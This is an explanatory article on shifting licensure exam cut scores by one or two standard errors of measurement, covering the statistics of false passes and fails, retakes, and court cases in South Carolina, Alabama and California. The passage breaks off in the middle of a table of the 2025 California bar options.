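# Shifting licensure cut scores by standard errors of measurement

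## What are a panel's cut score and the standard error of measurement?

In many occupations, a person must pass an examination to get a government licence to practise. The cut score, or pass mark, is the lowest score that passes. A panel of practitioners usually recommends it, and a board with authority over the licence then adopts, changes or rejects the recommendation. Some boards move the recommended mark by one or two standard errors of measurement (SEMs), up to protect the public or down to give candidates the benefit of the doubt. The SEM is the typical distance between a candidate's score on the day and the average score the same candidate would get over many equivalent versions of the test.

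### What a licensing examination decides

Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl explain in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (2025) that a person may not work in a licensed occupation without a licence, even after meeting every other requirement. The other requirements are usually a course of education and a period of supervised work. Certification is typically voluntary and marks a more advanced level of practice, such as a medical specialty, although in teaching it is effectively a licence. Margolis and colleagues cite estimates that the United States has more than 1,100 licensed occupations and that about 30 percent of American workers are in them.

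The examination separates candidates who have at least the minimum competence for safe practice from those who do not. How far a candidate is above the minimum makes no difference to the licence. Because competence comes in degrees, somebody has to choose the score at which passing begins. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) use the testing theorist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. The performance standard is a concept, the minimally adequate level of competence, and the passing score is the number that represents it on a particular test.

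### How a panel arrives at a cut score

Tannenbaum (2011), in *Setting Standards on The Praxis Series Tests*, reports published advice that a panel should have 10 to 15 members, and a warning that a panel of fewer than eight may be hard to defend. Most members do the job or teach it. They first describe the borderline candidate, a real or imagined person just competent enough to deserve a licence, and then estimate what that person would score.

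The most common procedure is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. Each panelist estimates, for each question, the probability that the borderline candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a panelist's estimates is the number of questions that panelist expects the borderline candidate to get right, and the average of these sums across the panel is the recommended cut score. On a five-question test, for example, one panelist might estimate 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 3.2. If two other panelists' estimates add up to 3.5 and 2.9, the recommended cut score is 3.2 out of 5, or 64 percent.

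Licensing bodies mostly use modified versions of the method, in which panelists see each other's ratings, discuss them and may change their own. In January 2024, Educational Testing Service (ETS), which makes the Praxis tests for American teachers, ran such an exercise with 13 educators from ten states for a test with 100 scored questions. According to ETS's *Multistate Standard-Setting Technical Report for the Praxis Technology and Engineering Education (5053)* (2024), the panelists' individual recommendations ranged from 51.45 to 79.40 in the first round. After discussion, the range narrowed to 56.05 to 75.55, still a gap of almost 20 points between the most lenient and strictest panelists. The average hardly moved, from 64.70 to 64.89, which ETS rounded up to a recommended cut score of 65.

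Part of the spread comes from the difficulty of the task. Margolis and colleagues point out that practitioners who took their own examination long ago may expect too much of a beginner, and that panelists who do not know how hard candidates prepare may expect too little.

Examinations in which candidates perform tasks in front of an examiner, such as questioning a simulated patient, often use borderline regression instead. The examiner gives each candidate a mark for the task and an overall rating such as fail, borderline or pass. Fitting a line to all the candidates' marks and ratings gives the cut score, which is the mark the line predicts for a borderline rating.

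### Why the panel recommends and the board adopts

The panel's cut score is a recommendation. Cizek and colleagues observe that panels rarely set standards themselves, and that a body such as a medical board or a state board of education has the power to implement, adjust or reject what they recommend. Sometimes the law makes this explicit, as in Indiana, where a state rule requires the Indiana State Board of Education (2021) to vote on the cut scores for teacher licensing tests after 30 days of public comment.

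One reason for the division is that there is no true cut score for the panel to discover, so setting a cut score means choosing which consequences to accept. Kane and Kane (2018), writing for the people who run American bar examinations, argue that groups set standards rather than find them, and that adopting a passing score therefore means adopting a policy. Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues (2018), in *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs*, add that licensing and certifying bodies typically have no outside measure of competence that could show one cut score to be more correct than another.

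A panel of practitioners is poorly placed to make that choice alone. Experienced members may benefit from a high cut score that keeps competitors out of the market, and educators may benefit from a low one that makes their courses look good. Patients and clients have a lot at stake, but most could not say how likely a beginner is to answer a question about drug doses correctly. Margolis and colleagues suggest that patients' and clients' interests can be considered in the instructions to the panel or in the board's review of its recommendation.

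### True scores, reliability and the SEM

Once the board has fixed the cut, it compares each candidate's observed score from a single sitting with it. A candidate who sat many equivalent versions of the test, with each sitting independent of the others, would not get the same score every time. The average of those scores is the candidate's true score. *Psychometric Issues in Licensure Testing* lists ambiguous questions, unclear directions and the room's lighting and temperature among the things that push a single score away from that average. The true score still reflects only what the test covers, so it misses anything the job requires that the test leaves out.

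Reliability is the consistency of scores across, for example, different occasions, different editions of a test or different raters, as Livingston explains in *Test Reliability* (2018). For calculation it is a number from 0 to 1: the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, or SD, the usual measure of how widely scores spread.) The rest of the variance is measurement error. An observed score is a true score plus an error, and if the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up to the variance of the observed scores. The error variance is therefore SD² × (1 − reliability), and its square root is the SEM:

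SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose the scores on an examination have an SD of 20 points and a reliability of 0.91. The variance of the scores is 400, of which 364 comes from true differences between candidates and 36 from error. The SEM is the square root of 36, so even with this high reliability, each candidate's score has a typical error of 6 points. The formula gives the same answer: 20 × √0.09 = 20 × 0.3 = 6.

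If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of candidates will get an observed score within one SEM of their true score. ETS (2024) gives Praxis candidates a similar explanation. In the example, about two-thirds of candidates score within 6 points of their long-run average, and about one in twenty score more than 12 points away from it.

This statement applies to candidates in general. If one candidate scores 60, the board cannot tell from the SEM whether that score is above or below the candidate's true score, and it does not follow that the true score has a two-thirds chance of lying between 54 and 66. If the average score on the examination is 80, candidates with true scores a little above 60 outnumber those with true scores a little below it, so an observed 60 more often comes from a stronger candidate who scored below their true score than from a weaker one who scored above it.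 The best estimate of this candidate's true score is 80 − 0.91 × 20, or 61.8. The correction is small because the test is reliable.

The SEM also depends on the candidate's score. Livingston (1981), in *Estimation of the Conditional Standard Error of Measurement for Stratified Tests*, notes that it is largest for candidates who get about half the questions right and smaller for those with nearly perfect scores. On pass/fail tests, most candidates score between 80 and 90 percent, while the cut score tends to lie between 60 and 70, so an SEM averaged over all candidates can understate the error at the cut, where the decisions are in doubt. Psychometricians therefore calculate a conditional SEM, the SEM at one particular score. For a score of x on a test of n one-point questions, a common formula is √(x(n − x)/(n − 1)). On a 100-question test, this gives 4.79 points at a score of 65, the figure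 that ETS reports for its recommended cut, and 3.59 points at a score of 85.

### False passes and false fails

Because observed scores contain error, some candidates pass although their true scores are below the standard (false passes), and others fail although their true scores meet it (false fails). With a cut score of 70 and an SEM of 6, a candidate with a true score of 67 would pass on about three sittings in ten. A candidate whose true score is exactly 70 has a roughly even chance of passing, so about half of the borderline candidates whom the panel judged just good enough will fail.

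Margolis and colleagues treat a false fail as a harm to the candidate and a false pass as a harm to society. The candidate loses a career, or at least the time until the next sitting, while the public gets a practitioner who falls short of the standard. False fails can also harm the public by reducing the supply of practitioners. In law, according to Kane and Kane, this can mean higher fees, heavier caseloads, and some people being unable to afford a lawyer. A board can't correct individual mistakes because it never sees true scores. It knows only that some candidates near the cut are on the wrong side of it, and moving the cut reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

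The standard error of the cut, also called the standard error of judgment, measures how much the recommended cut score would vary if equivalent panels repeated the standard-setting exercise. It is separate from the SEM, which describes candidates' scores. For the 2024 Praxis test, the standard error of the cut was 1.52 points and the SEM at the cut was 4.79.

### The shift

In this practice, the panel recommends a cut score, and the board adopts that score plus or minus one or two SEMs. With a recommendation of 70 and an SEM of 6, the board would choose among 58, 64, 70, 76 and 82. ETS lists such options in its technical report for state education agencies, using the conditional SEM of 4.79 and rounding each result up to a whole number.

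| Possible cut score | Points out of 100 | Reported Praxis score (scale of 100 to 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Two SEMs below the recommendation | 56 | 144 |
| One SEM below | 61 | 151 |
| The panel's recommendation | 65 | 157 |
| One SEM above | 70 | 164 |
| Two SEMs above | 75 | 171 |

The lowest and highest options are 19 points apart, about the same as the gap between the most lenient and strictest panelists. ETS leaves the choice to each state. In its report, it treats an upward adjustment as a sign of more stringent expectations and a downward one as a sign of more lenient ones. It asks states to consider which kind of wrong decision they most want to avoid, and adds that "there is no correct decision". Fabrey and colleagues accept that a board may base an adjustment on a standard error, but they want a clear rationale and a conversation with a psychometrician first, because the candidates'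 error and the panel's error are different quantities and a board could use either.

Boards do depart from their panels' recommendations, though often by less than one SEM. Tannenbaum reports that 13 states that convened their own panels set passing scores for 37 Praxis tests between 2008 and 2010, and changed the panel's recommendation by an average of about 5 points on the reported scale. The average change was about 1 point among 26 states that relied on joint panels drawn from several states, across 10 tests. On the 2024 test, one SEM at the cut is 6 or 7 points on that scale. The averages include changes made for any reason, so they do not measure how many boards chose a shift because it equalled a standard error.

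## What does moving the cut by one or two standard errors do to who passes?

Suppose that candidates' observed scores on a hypothetical examination follow a bell curve with a mean of 145 and an SD of 20, that the SEM is 6 (so the reliability is 0.91), and that the panel recommends a cut score of 130. A candidate is competent if their true score is at least 130. The board can lower the cut by one or two SEMs, to 124 or 118, or raise it by the same amounts, to 136 or 142.

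For simplicity, the example uses the same SEM for every candidate instead of a conditional SEM for each score. It also treats the panel's 130 as the right standard, which leaves out the panel's own error.

### A candidate exactly at the standard

A candidate with a true score of 130 has a 50 percent chance of passing at the panel's cut. If the board raises the cut by one SEM, the candidate must score at least one SEM above their true score to pass, and the chance falls to 16 percent. Raising the cut by two SEMs reduces the chance to 2 percent. Lowering it by one SEM increases the chance to 84 percent, and lowering it by two increases it to 98 percent.

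Raising the cut by one SEM fails about five in six of the borderline candidates, whom the panel judged just good enough to pass. This proportion is the same for any test with normally distributed errors, however reliable it is. A more reliable test has a smaller SEM, so the cut moves fewer points, but borderline candidates are still one SEM below it.

A longer test does not help a candidate exactly at an unshifted cut either. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated multiple-choice examinations of up to 300 questions. Even with 300 questions, about 47 percent of the candidates exactly at the cut failed. Extra questions did reduce errors for candidates a little further away. Each simulated candidate had a fixed probability of knowing an answer, and those with a probability of at least 0.50 should have passed.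 Candidates with a probability of 0.45 wrongly passed 24 percent of the time with 100 questions and 9 percent with 300.

### The whole group

Most candidates are not borderline, so the effect on the group depends on how many have true scores near 130. Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, calculates the share of false passes by multiplying the share of candidates at each true score below the standard by their chance of scoring at or above the cut, then adding the products. The same method gives the share of false fails, using true scores at or above the standard and the chance of scoring below the cut.

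In the example, 78.4 percent of candidates are competent and 21.6 percent are not. The five possible cuts give these results, all as percentages of the whole group:

| Cut score | Pass rate | False passes | False fails | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 (−2 SEM) | 91 | 12.8 | 0.1 | 12.9 |
| 124 (−1 SEM) | 85 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| 130 (panel's cut) | 77 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 136 (+1 SEM) | 67 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
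| 142 (+2 SEM) | 56 | 0.1 | 22.5 | 22.6 |

For a group of 1,000 candidates, raising the cut by one SEM prevents about 24 false passes and adds about 76 false fails, or roughly 3 extra false fails for each false pass avoided. Raising it by a second SEM prevents only about 6 more false passes, because few are left, and adds about 108 false fails, or about 18 for each false pass avoided. At a cut score of 142, 29 percent of the competent candidates fail.

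Lowering the cut also has diminishing returns, but it adds fewer errors for each one avoided than raising the cut does. The first SEM downward adds about 1.4 false passes for each false fail avoided, and the second adds nearly 7. Raising the cut adds more because the average score is 145, so more candidates score just above 130 than just below it.

Rudner's example is a simulated 50-question test with the cut near the 40th percentile. Lowering the cut by about four-tenths of the test's average standard error raises false passes from 6.5 to 9.8 percent of candidates and reduces false fails from 5.0 to 2.7 percent. This is again about 1.4 extra false passes for each false fail avoided.

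Margolis and colleagues suggest that a board may find the percentage of correct decisions easier to understand than an SEM. But the percentage alone doesn't show a board whether the errors are false passes or false fails. In the example, 93 percent of decisions are correct at the panel's cut, 91 percent after lowering it by one SEM and 88 percent after raising it by one SEM. The last two figures are similar, but about nine in ten of the errors are false passes after the reduction, and about 19 in 20 are false fails after the rise.

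### How much worse must a false pass be?

A board that raises the cut presumably thinks a false pass is worse than a false fail. Margolis and colleagues say the harms of the two errors are difficult to estimate and balance, so few boards could say how much worse. But a board can run the calculation in reverse to find how harmful a false pass would have to be, relative to a false fail, for a given cut to be the best choice. It can then consider whether it agrees with that ratio.

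Suppose the board is thinking of raising the cut by a single point. The change affects only the candidates whose scores are in that one-point gap. Call the competent share of them p. These candidates would have passed correctly and now become false fails. The rest, a share of 1 − p, would have been false passes and now fail correctly. The rise is worth making if

(1 − p) × cost of a false pass > p × cost of a false fail.

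As the cut goes up, p rises, so each further point does less good and more harm. The best cut is where the good and harm are equal, which happens when a false pass is p/(1 − p) times as bad as a false fail. The US National Academies give an equivalent condition for medical tests, where the best threshold depends on how bad each error is, how common the disease is, and how often people with and without it get a result exactly at the threshold.

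To find p, we need the distribution of true scores among candidates with the same observed score. For an observed score of 136, which is 9 points below the mean, the best estimate of the true score is 145 − 0.91 × 9, or 136.8. These candidates' true scores vary around that estimate with an SD of 6 × √0.91, or 5.7. The standard of 130 is 1.19 of these SDs below the estimate, so 88.3 percent of these candidates are competent and 11.7 percent are not. Dividing 88.3 by 11.7 gives a cost ratio of about 7.5.

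| Cut score | Competent share of candidates who score exactly this | Cost ratio at which this cut is best |
|---|---|---|
| 118 (−2 SEM) | 5% | A false fail is about 20 times as bad as a false pass |
| 124 (−1 SEM) | 24% | A false fail is about 3 times as bad |
| 130 (panel's cut) | 59% | A false pass is about 1.5 times as bad as a false fail |
| 136 (+1 SEM) | 88% | A false pass is about 7.5 times as bad |
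| 142 (+2 SEM) | 98% | A false pass is about 61 times as bad |

Raising the cut by one SEM, from 130 to 136, adds an average of about 3 false fails for each false pass avoided. The figure of 7.5 applies only to the last of those six points, while the first point adds about 1.5 false fails per false pass avoided. A board that thinks a false pass is 4 times as bad as a false fail would do better with a cut of 136 than with 130, but better still with about 134.

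This derivation gives no reason to shift the cut by whole SEMs. *The Cut-Score Operating Function* (Grabovsky and Wainer, 2017) describes a tool that plots the error rate against every possible cut, using weights the user chooses for the two errors. The plot shows where the error rate barely changes with the cut and where it changes sharply. In the example with equal weights, the curve is almost flat just below 130 but steep between 136 and 142, where wrong decisions increase from 12.4 to 22.6 percent of candidates.

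### Why the unshifted cut is not neutral

In the example, 59 percent of the candidates who score exactly 130 are competent. Leaving the cut at 130 is therefore the best choice only if a false pass is about 1.5 times as bad as a false fail.

This happens because 130 is below the group's average. Candidates who score below average tend to have true scores slightly higher than the scores they got, and for a candidate who scores 130, the best estimate is 131.35. A candidate whose true score is 130 still has an even chance of passing, but the cost ratio depends on how likely a candidate who scores 130 is to be competent.

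If passing an incompetent candidate and failing a competent one were equally bad, the best cut would be about 128.5, the score at which half the candidates are competent. Moving the cut there would reduce wrong decisions by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the current cut is close to neutral. But it already slightly favors protecting the public, even before a board adds an SEM for that purpose.

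### How the candidate group changes the result

The same shift has different effects on other groups and tests. The panel's cut stays at 130 throughout the next table. The weak group has a mean of 115 instead of 145. The less reliable test has a reliability of 0.80, which makes the SEM 8.9 points and puts the raised cut at about 139. The crowded group has a mean of 130 and an SD of only 10.

| Example | False passes and false fails at the panel's cut (% of candidates) | After a rise of one SEM | Extra false fails per false pass avoided | Cost ratio at which +1 SEM is best |
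|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 and 4.2 | 0.7 and 11.7 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Weak group | 4.2 and 3.1 | 0.8 and 7.7 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Less reliable test | 4.2 and 6.7 | 0.9 and 19.0 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Crowded group | 10.2 and 10.2 | 2.3 and 24.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

When most candidates are below the standard, a score just above the cut is more likely to be due to luck. Only 41 percent of the candidates in this weaker group who score 130 are competent, so even a board that thinks the two errors equally bad would raise the cut, by about 1.5 points. A one-SEM rise is best when a false pass is about 3 times as bad as a false fail, compared with 7.5 times in the original group. Most of the few competent candidates in the weaker group are only a little above the standard, so 36 percent of them fail after the rise, compared with 15 percent in the original group.

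A less reliable test produces more false passes and more false fails even before the board moves the cut. It also has a larger SEM, so adding one SEM moves the cut furthest on the least reliable tests. In the example, the pass rate falls from 77 to 62 percent and almost a quarter of the competent candidates fail. Better measurement reduces both kinds of error at once, which moving the cut cannot do. When Rudner added ten questions to his simulated test, chosen to measure best near the cut, false passes fell from 6.5 to 4.8 percent and false fails from 5.0 to 3.6 percent.

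Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, point out that the SEM is relatively insensitive to which group takes the test. Reliability depends more on the group because it compares the error with the spread of scores. A test with an SEM of 6 has a reliability of 0.91 when the SD is 20 but only 0.64 when it is 10. In the group with the smaller SD, where many candidates are near the cut, about one in five gets the wrong result before any shift, and half of the competent candidates fail after the cut rises by one SEM. In a simulation by Pink and colleagues, 24 questions were enough for 90 percent of decisions to be correct when candidates were spread evenly over the whole range, but 71 were needed when more candidates were near the cut.

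Because of these differences, a board that always adds one SEM is in effect treating a false pass as worse in some groups than in others. The rule implies a ratio of about 3 for the weak group, 7.5 for the original group, and 10 for a stronger group in which 90 percent pass at the panel's cut.

Real scores may also depart from a bell curve. In 2023, a working group of the Nevada Department of Education (NDE) considered lowering the cut by one SEM on the basic skills tests for teachers. NDE's *Using Multiple Measures of Demonstrating Competency for Teacher Licensure* (2023) estimates that the pass rate in reading would rise from 89.59 to 92.08 percent. If the scores followed a bell curve and had a reliability of 0.91, the same shift would raise the rate to about 94 percent. A board can estimate the change in its pass rate directly from its own candidates' scores. It needs a model to estimate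 how many of the additional passes would be false, because that depends on true scores.

### What retakes change

So far we have assumed that each candidate takes the test once, but most licensing bodies let people who fail try again. Margolis and colleagues note that retakes raise the rate of false passes. A candidate below the standard gets several chances at a lucky score and doesn't have to test again after passing.

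Suppose everyone who fails in the original example retakes the exam until they pass or have taken it three times. Assume also that true scores don't change between attempts and that the measurement errors are independent. A false fail is now a competent candidate who fails all three times.

| Cut score | Sittings allowed | False passes (% of candidates) | False fails (% of candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
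| 130 (panel's cut) | 1 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 130 (panel's cut) | 3 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| 136 (+1 SEM) | 1 | 0.7 | 11.7 |
| 136 (+1 SEM) | 3 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

When candidates are allowed three sittings, raising the cut by one SEM adds about 0.7 false fails for each false pass avoided, compared with about 3 when they are allowed one. The raised cut with three sittings produces slightly fewer errors of each kind than the panel's cut with one sitting, because the board has more information about the candidates who fail at first. Margolis and colleagues mention this reason for a higher cut but warn that a further adjustment may be inappropriate if the panel already took retakes into account. The figures also don't count the delay for competent candidates who pass at the second or third attempt.

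Rudner underestimates how many competent candidates would still fail after retakes. On his test, 8.5 percent of competent candidates fail a single sitting, and he cubes this figure to conclude that about 0.06 percent would fail three times. Cubing assumes that every competent candidate has the same chance of failing, but those who fail once are mostly close to the standard and are likely to fail again. In the example here, cubing implies that 0.015 percent of competent candidates would fail three times, while the full calculation gives about 0.5 percent. For a candidate whose true score is exactly 130, the chance of failing three times is 12.5 percent at the panel's cut and about 60 percent if the cut rises by one SEM.

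## Why have licensing bodies lowered the cut to give candidates the benefit of the doubt?

The usual defense of lowering the cut is an argument about fairness to the individual candidate:

1. A competent candidate can score just below the cut because of measurement error alone.
2. Refusing a licence does serious harm to an identifiable person.
3. A body that imposes serious harm on someone should carry the burden of proof.
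4. The board should therefore fail only candidates whose scores are clearly below the standard.

Boards define "clearly below" as a number of SEMs. This works like a significance test in which the board assumes the candidate is competent and has to disprove it. The more SEMs a board subtracts, the stronger the proof it needs to fail someone. A candidate exactly at the standard fails 16 percent of the time after a one-SEM reduction, but about 0.1 percent after three. The argument does not establish how much proof is enough, and boards have subtracted one, two and three SEMs.

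### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is true, but an incompetent candidate can just as easily score slightly above the cut. In the hypothetical examination with a cut of 130, 53 percent of the candidates who score 129 are competent, and 35 percent of those who score 131 are not. Measurement error therefore makes both passes and fails uncertain, and is not by itself a reason to lower the cut. Candidates are also less likely to be competent the further they score below the cut. About four in ten of those who pass only because the cut is lowered by one SEM are competent, compared with about one in eight of the additional candidates who pass when it is lowered by a second SEM.

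The argument therefore depends on treating the two mistakes differently. The harm to a failed candidate can be serious. Alice Richardson taught in Lamar County, Alabama, for three years and lost her job in 1986 after repeatedly failing the state's certification test. In *Richardson v. Lamar County Bd. of Educ.*, Judge Thompson (1989) found that the school board would have rehired her if she had passed.

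False passes harm people too, though those people are harder to identify. Children with an incompetent teacher can rarely trace a poor education to a pass mark, so they do not appeal to the board or sue it. A wrongly failed candidate is also harmed less if they can soon retake the test.

The third premise is the most contestable. The argument for it is that people could do the work freely if the state did not forbid it, so the state should have to justify keeping them out. Margolis and colleagues describe a Utah case in which a court allowed a woman to braid hair without a licence because braiding fell outside the licensing board's interest in protecting the public. The state there had to justify requiring a licence at all, but it does not follow that, once a requirement is justified, the state must also prove each failing candidate incompetent.

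The purpose of a licence suggests that the public should get the benefit of the doubt, rather than the candidate. Clients rely on a licence because they cannot judge competence themselves. As Thompson put it, a licensing test has to support the inference that those who pass have the knowledge needed to protect the public. If the board lowers the cut by two SEMs, a pass means only that the board could not show the candidate to be incompetent. A candidate whose true score is one SEM below the standard then passes 84 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent at the panel's cut.

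### Health workers and medical students

A panel in Malawi used something close to the benefit-of-the-doubt argument in 2017. Community health workers there visit households, screen people for common diseases and help patients keep to their treatment. *Determining whether Community Health Workers are 'Deployment Ready' Using Standard Setting* (Taylor, Nhlema and colleagues, 2018) describes the written test that trainees in Neno district take after a five-day course run by the aid organisation Partners In Health with the Ministry of Health. The result decides whether a trainee can start work, though passing does not confer a legal licence.

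The panel's 12 members used the Ebel method. They sorted the questions into nine categories by importance and difficulty, then estimated what proportion of just-competent workers would correctly answer a question in each category. When they discussed what would happen to trainees who failed, they wanted to protect clients but worried that some trainees would fail because they were not used to tests or struggled with written ones. Others might narrowly miss the mark although they could work safely with extra supervision. The panel therefore lowered the mark by one SEM, to 53.3 percent. Another reason Taylor and colleagues give is that the program had never used a pass mark before.

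Of the 129 trainees in the first group, 68 percent scored above the panel's original mark, and another 11 percent passed because of the reduction. The panel decided that the 11 percent should meet their supervisors more often during their first few months. Trainees below the lowered mark would get more training and take the test again before starting work.

These arrangements reduce the harm from both kinds of mistake, so the case for leniency is stronger here than for a licence that comes with no supervision. But the SEM does not measure part of what concerned the panel. A trainee who struggles with written tests will tend to score too low at every sitting, which lowers the true score itself. The original cut score was also uncertain, because the panelists' ratings agreed only slightly more than chance would produce. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement,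 agreement was 0.064 for importance and 0.074 for difficulty.

Some medical schools routinely subtract an SEM. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, studied an examination for second-year students in the United Arab Emirates and subtracted one SEM from every cut score before deciding who passed. The scores had an SD of 15 percentage points and a reliability of 0.91, so the SEM was 4.5 points, and the teachers' cut fell from 69.1 to about 64.6 percent. Kassab and colleagues say the subtraction accounts for measurement error and makes the decisions more defensible, but measurement error alone would equally justify adding 4.5 points.

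### South Carolina's teacher examinations

South Carolina had to explain its reductions in court. The state required teachers to take the National Teacher Examinations, which ETS produced, and from 1969 to 1976 it set a minimum combined score of 975 for a full certificate in every subject. ETS urged the state to check whether this minimum was valid. In 1975, the federal government and two teachers' associations sued, arguing that the minimum discriminated against Black candidates, who failed more often than white candidates.

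According to *United States v. State of South Carolina* (1978), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina, ETS then ran a study with 456 teacher educators from all 25 of the state's training institutions. Half of the study checked whether the questions matched what the institutions taught. In the other half, panels of about ten people recommended a cut score for each field, using a procedure much like the Angoff method.

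In 1976, the State Board of Education set passing marks below the study's in all 18 fields, by one SEM in 2 fields, two SEMs in 12 and three SEMs in 4. The table shows five of these fields. The percentages are ETS's figures for students who took the examinations in their final year of college between 1973 and 1975, as reprinted in *Hon. Cyril B. Busbee* (1978), a letter from the South Carolina Attorney General to the state's superintendent of education.

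| Field | Panels' mark | Adopted mark | Reduction | Scored above the panels' mark | Scored above the adopted mark | Scored above 974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1069 | 1041 | 1 SEM | 81% | 85% | 92% |
| Early childhood education | 1124 | 1052 | 2 SEMs | 66% | 81% | 90% |
| Elementary education | 1194 | 1132 | 2 SEMs | 46% | 62% | 88% |
| Business education | 1167 | 1071 | 3 SEMs | 37% | 53% | 71% |
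| Mathematics | 1203 | 1113 | 3 SEMs | 44% | 67% | 87% |

Across all 18 fields, about 52 percent of these students scored above the panels' marks, 68 percent above the adopted marks and 87 percent above 974. The State Board of Education was more lenient than the panels, but it still made certification harder than before in every field except agriculture.

Measurement error cannot explain why the State Board of Education lowered the cut by three SEMs in mathematics and one in English. The SEM already reflects each test's precision, so a board that wanted to give all candidates the same benefit of the doubt would subtract the same number of SEMs in every field. The board had also considered possible sampling error in the study, the consistency of the panels' results, teacher supply and demand in each field, and the racial composition of the teaching force. The court listed these factors but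 did not link any of them to the reduction in a particular field.

The court ruled for the state. It held that lowering the marks "to account for various statistical and human factors" was reasonable, without weighing those factors separately. The plaintiffs had questioned 81 panelists from the study under oath and argued that many had not prepared or had misunderstood their instructions. The court found less misunderstanding than they claimed, and reasoned that marks so far below the recommendations left a substantial margin for error. On the constitutional claim, it noted that most of the marks were well below ETS's recommendations and that nobody had shown them to be arbitrarily high.

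The court allowed the state to lower the marks, but did not say that fairness to candidates required it. The plaintiffs challenged only the exclusion of candidates, and nobody sued on behalf of pupils who might get an incompetent teacher. A lower mark is easier to defend against such a lawsuit, whether or not it leads to better decisions.

Later in 1978, after the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *National Education Ass'n v. South Carolina*, the state's attorney general used the SEM to limit further leniency. The legislature had arranged for the mark to return automatically to 975 if it took no other action in 1979, and the attorney general warned that this would create a great risk of legal action. Among the fields with an adopted combined mark, 975 was within three SEMs of the panels' mark only in agriculture, so the study did not support using it elsewhere.

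ETS still lists lower cuts as options for the states, and Nevada considered a one-SEM reduction in 2023, but it is less clear how often states choose a lower cut. Tannenbaum reports average changes without separating increases from reductions.

### Teacher shortages

The South Carolina court discussed teacher shortages when it considered the old mark of 975, under which the state had certified some teachers who fell short of the 1976 standard. The judges reasoned that if teachers are scarce, a high mark may leave classrooms without a teacher, and a less than fully competent teacher may be better than none. They held that a state may accept some unqualified teachers if it judges this to be in the public interest.

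The judges did not find that South Carolina had a shortage, and elsewhere in the opinion they described the applicants as competing for relatively few jobs. The passage is therefore better evidence of what a state may lawfully do than of why South Carolina lowered its marks, although the State Board of Education did consider supply and demand, among other factors.

Lowering the cut because of a shortage is different from giving candidates the benefit of the doubt, which means allowing that a candidate who scores below the cut may be competent. People who cite a shortage accept that the candidate may not be competent but argue that the public is still better off with that person than with nobody. A shortage makes a false fail worse, because the public also loses a practitioner it needs. In the hypothetical examination, lowering the cut by one SEM is best if a false fail is about three times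 as bad as a false pass, and that could be a reasonable judgment if enough classrooms have no teacher.

The size of the reduction should then depend on the number of vacancies, how poor the alternatives are, and how many more people would pass, none of which the SEM measures. The reduction could differ between mathematics and English, and it should end when the shortage ends.

### Pass rates in Alabama

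Alabama also lowered its marks by three SEMs, but its original marks were much worse. In 1980, the state hired a private company to develop 36 teacher examinations within a year. According to Thompson, the company asked teachers whether a candidate with minimum knowledge should be able to answer each question, and then applied a statistical formula to their yes-or-no answers. The resulting marks were so high that none of the more than 500 people who first took the core examination would have passed.

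The company changed the formula several times without consulting the state, but 78 percent of the core candidates would still have failed, as would 93 percent in school counseling and 97 percent in library media. The company then offered to lower the cut by two or three SEMs, and the state chose three. Thompson found that the state did this to reach a "politically" acceptable pass rate, knowing that the examinations did not measure competence.

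The benefit-of-the-doubt argument works only if the original cut represents the standard. In Alabama, the original cut had no clear relation to competence, so a score three SEMs below it did not represent competence either. A reduction expressed in SEMs is also weak evidence of a board's motive. South Carolina subtracted the same number of SEMs in four fields after a study that its court accepted, while Thompson concluded that none of Alabama's examinations had valid content.

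Large racial differences remained after the reduction. Between 1981 and 1985, 91 percent of white candidates and 41 percent of Black candidates passed the early childhood examination on their first attempt. In elementary education, the figures were 94 and 50 percent. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law generally treats a group's pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Richardson won her case partly because the Black pass rates on the two examinations she had taken were about half the white rates.

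Some reductions are meant to narrow such gaps. Education Week (1991) reported on an Alabama settlement that lowered the passing scores by 12 points. For Black candidates who still failed, college grades would count for half of the decision. If the Black pass rate was still less than 90 percent of the white rate, the state would certify more of the most highly qualified Black candidates until the gap was small enough.

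This motive also calls for a different calculation, because a shift of one or two SEMs may leave most of the gap in pass rates. If Black and white candidates' scores on the early childhood examination followed bell curves with the same SD, the state would have had to lower the mark by a further 1.5 SDs to bring the Black pass rate up to 90 percent of the white rate. On a test with a reliability of 0.91, that is another five SEMs. A board concerned about unequal pass rates would need to look at the gap itself and its causes.

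### California's February 2025 bar examination

California lowered the passing mark for its February 2025 bar examination because technical and administrative problems had disrupted the examination for many candidates. The State Bar stated the size of the reduction in SEMs. In its petition to the state supreme court, the State Bar of California (2025) set out four possible marks.

| Possible mark | Multiple choice (out of 171) | Written (out of 700) | Total |
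|---|---|---|---|
| Panels' recommendation | 129 | 518 | 647 |
| Psychometrician's recommendation | 120 | 440 | 560 |
| One SEM lower | 117 | 430 | 547 |
| Two SEMs lower | 114 | 420 | 534 |

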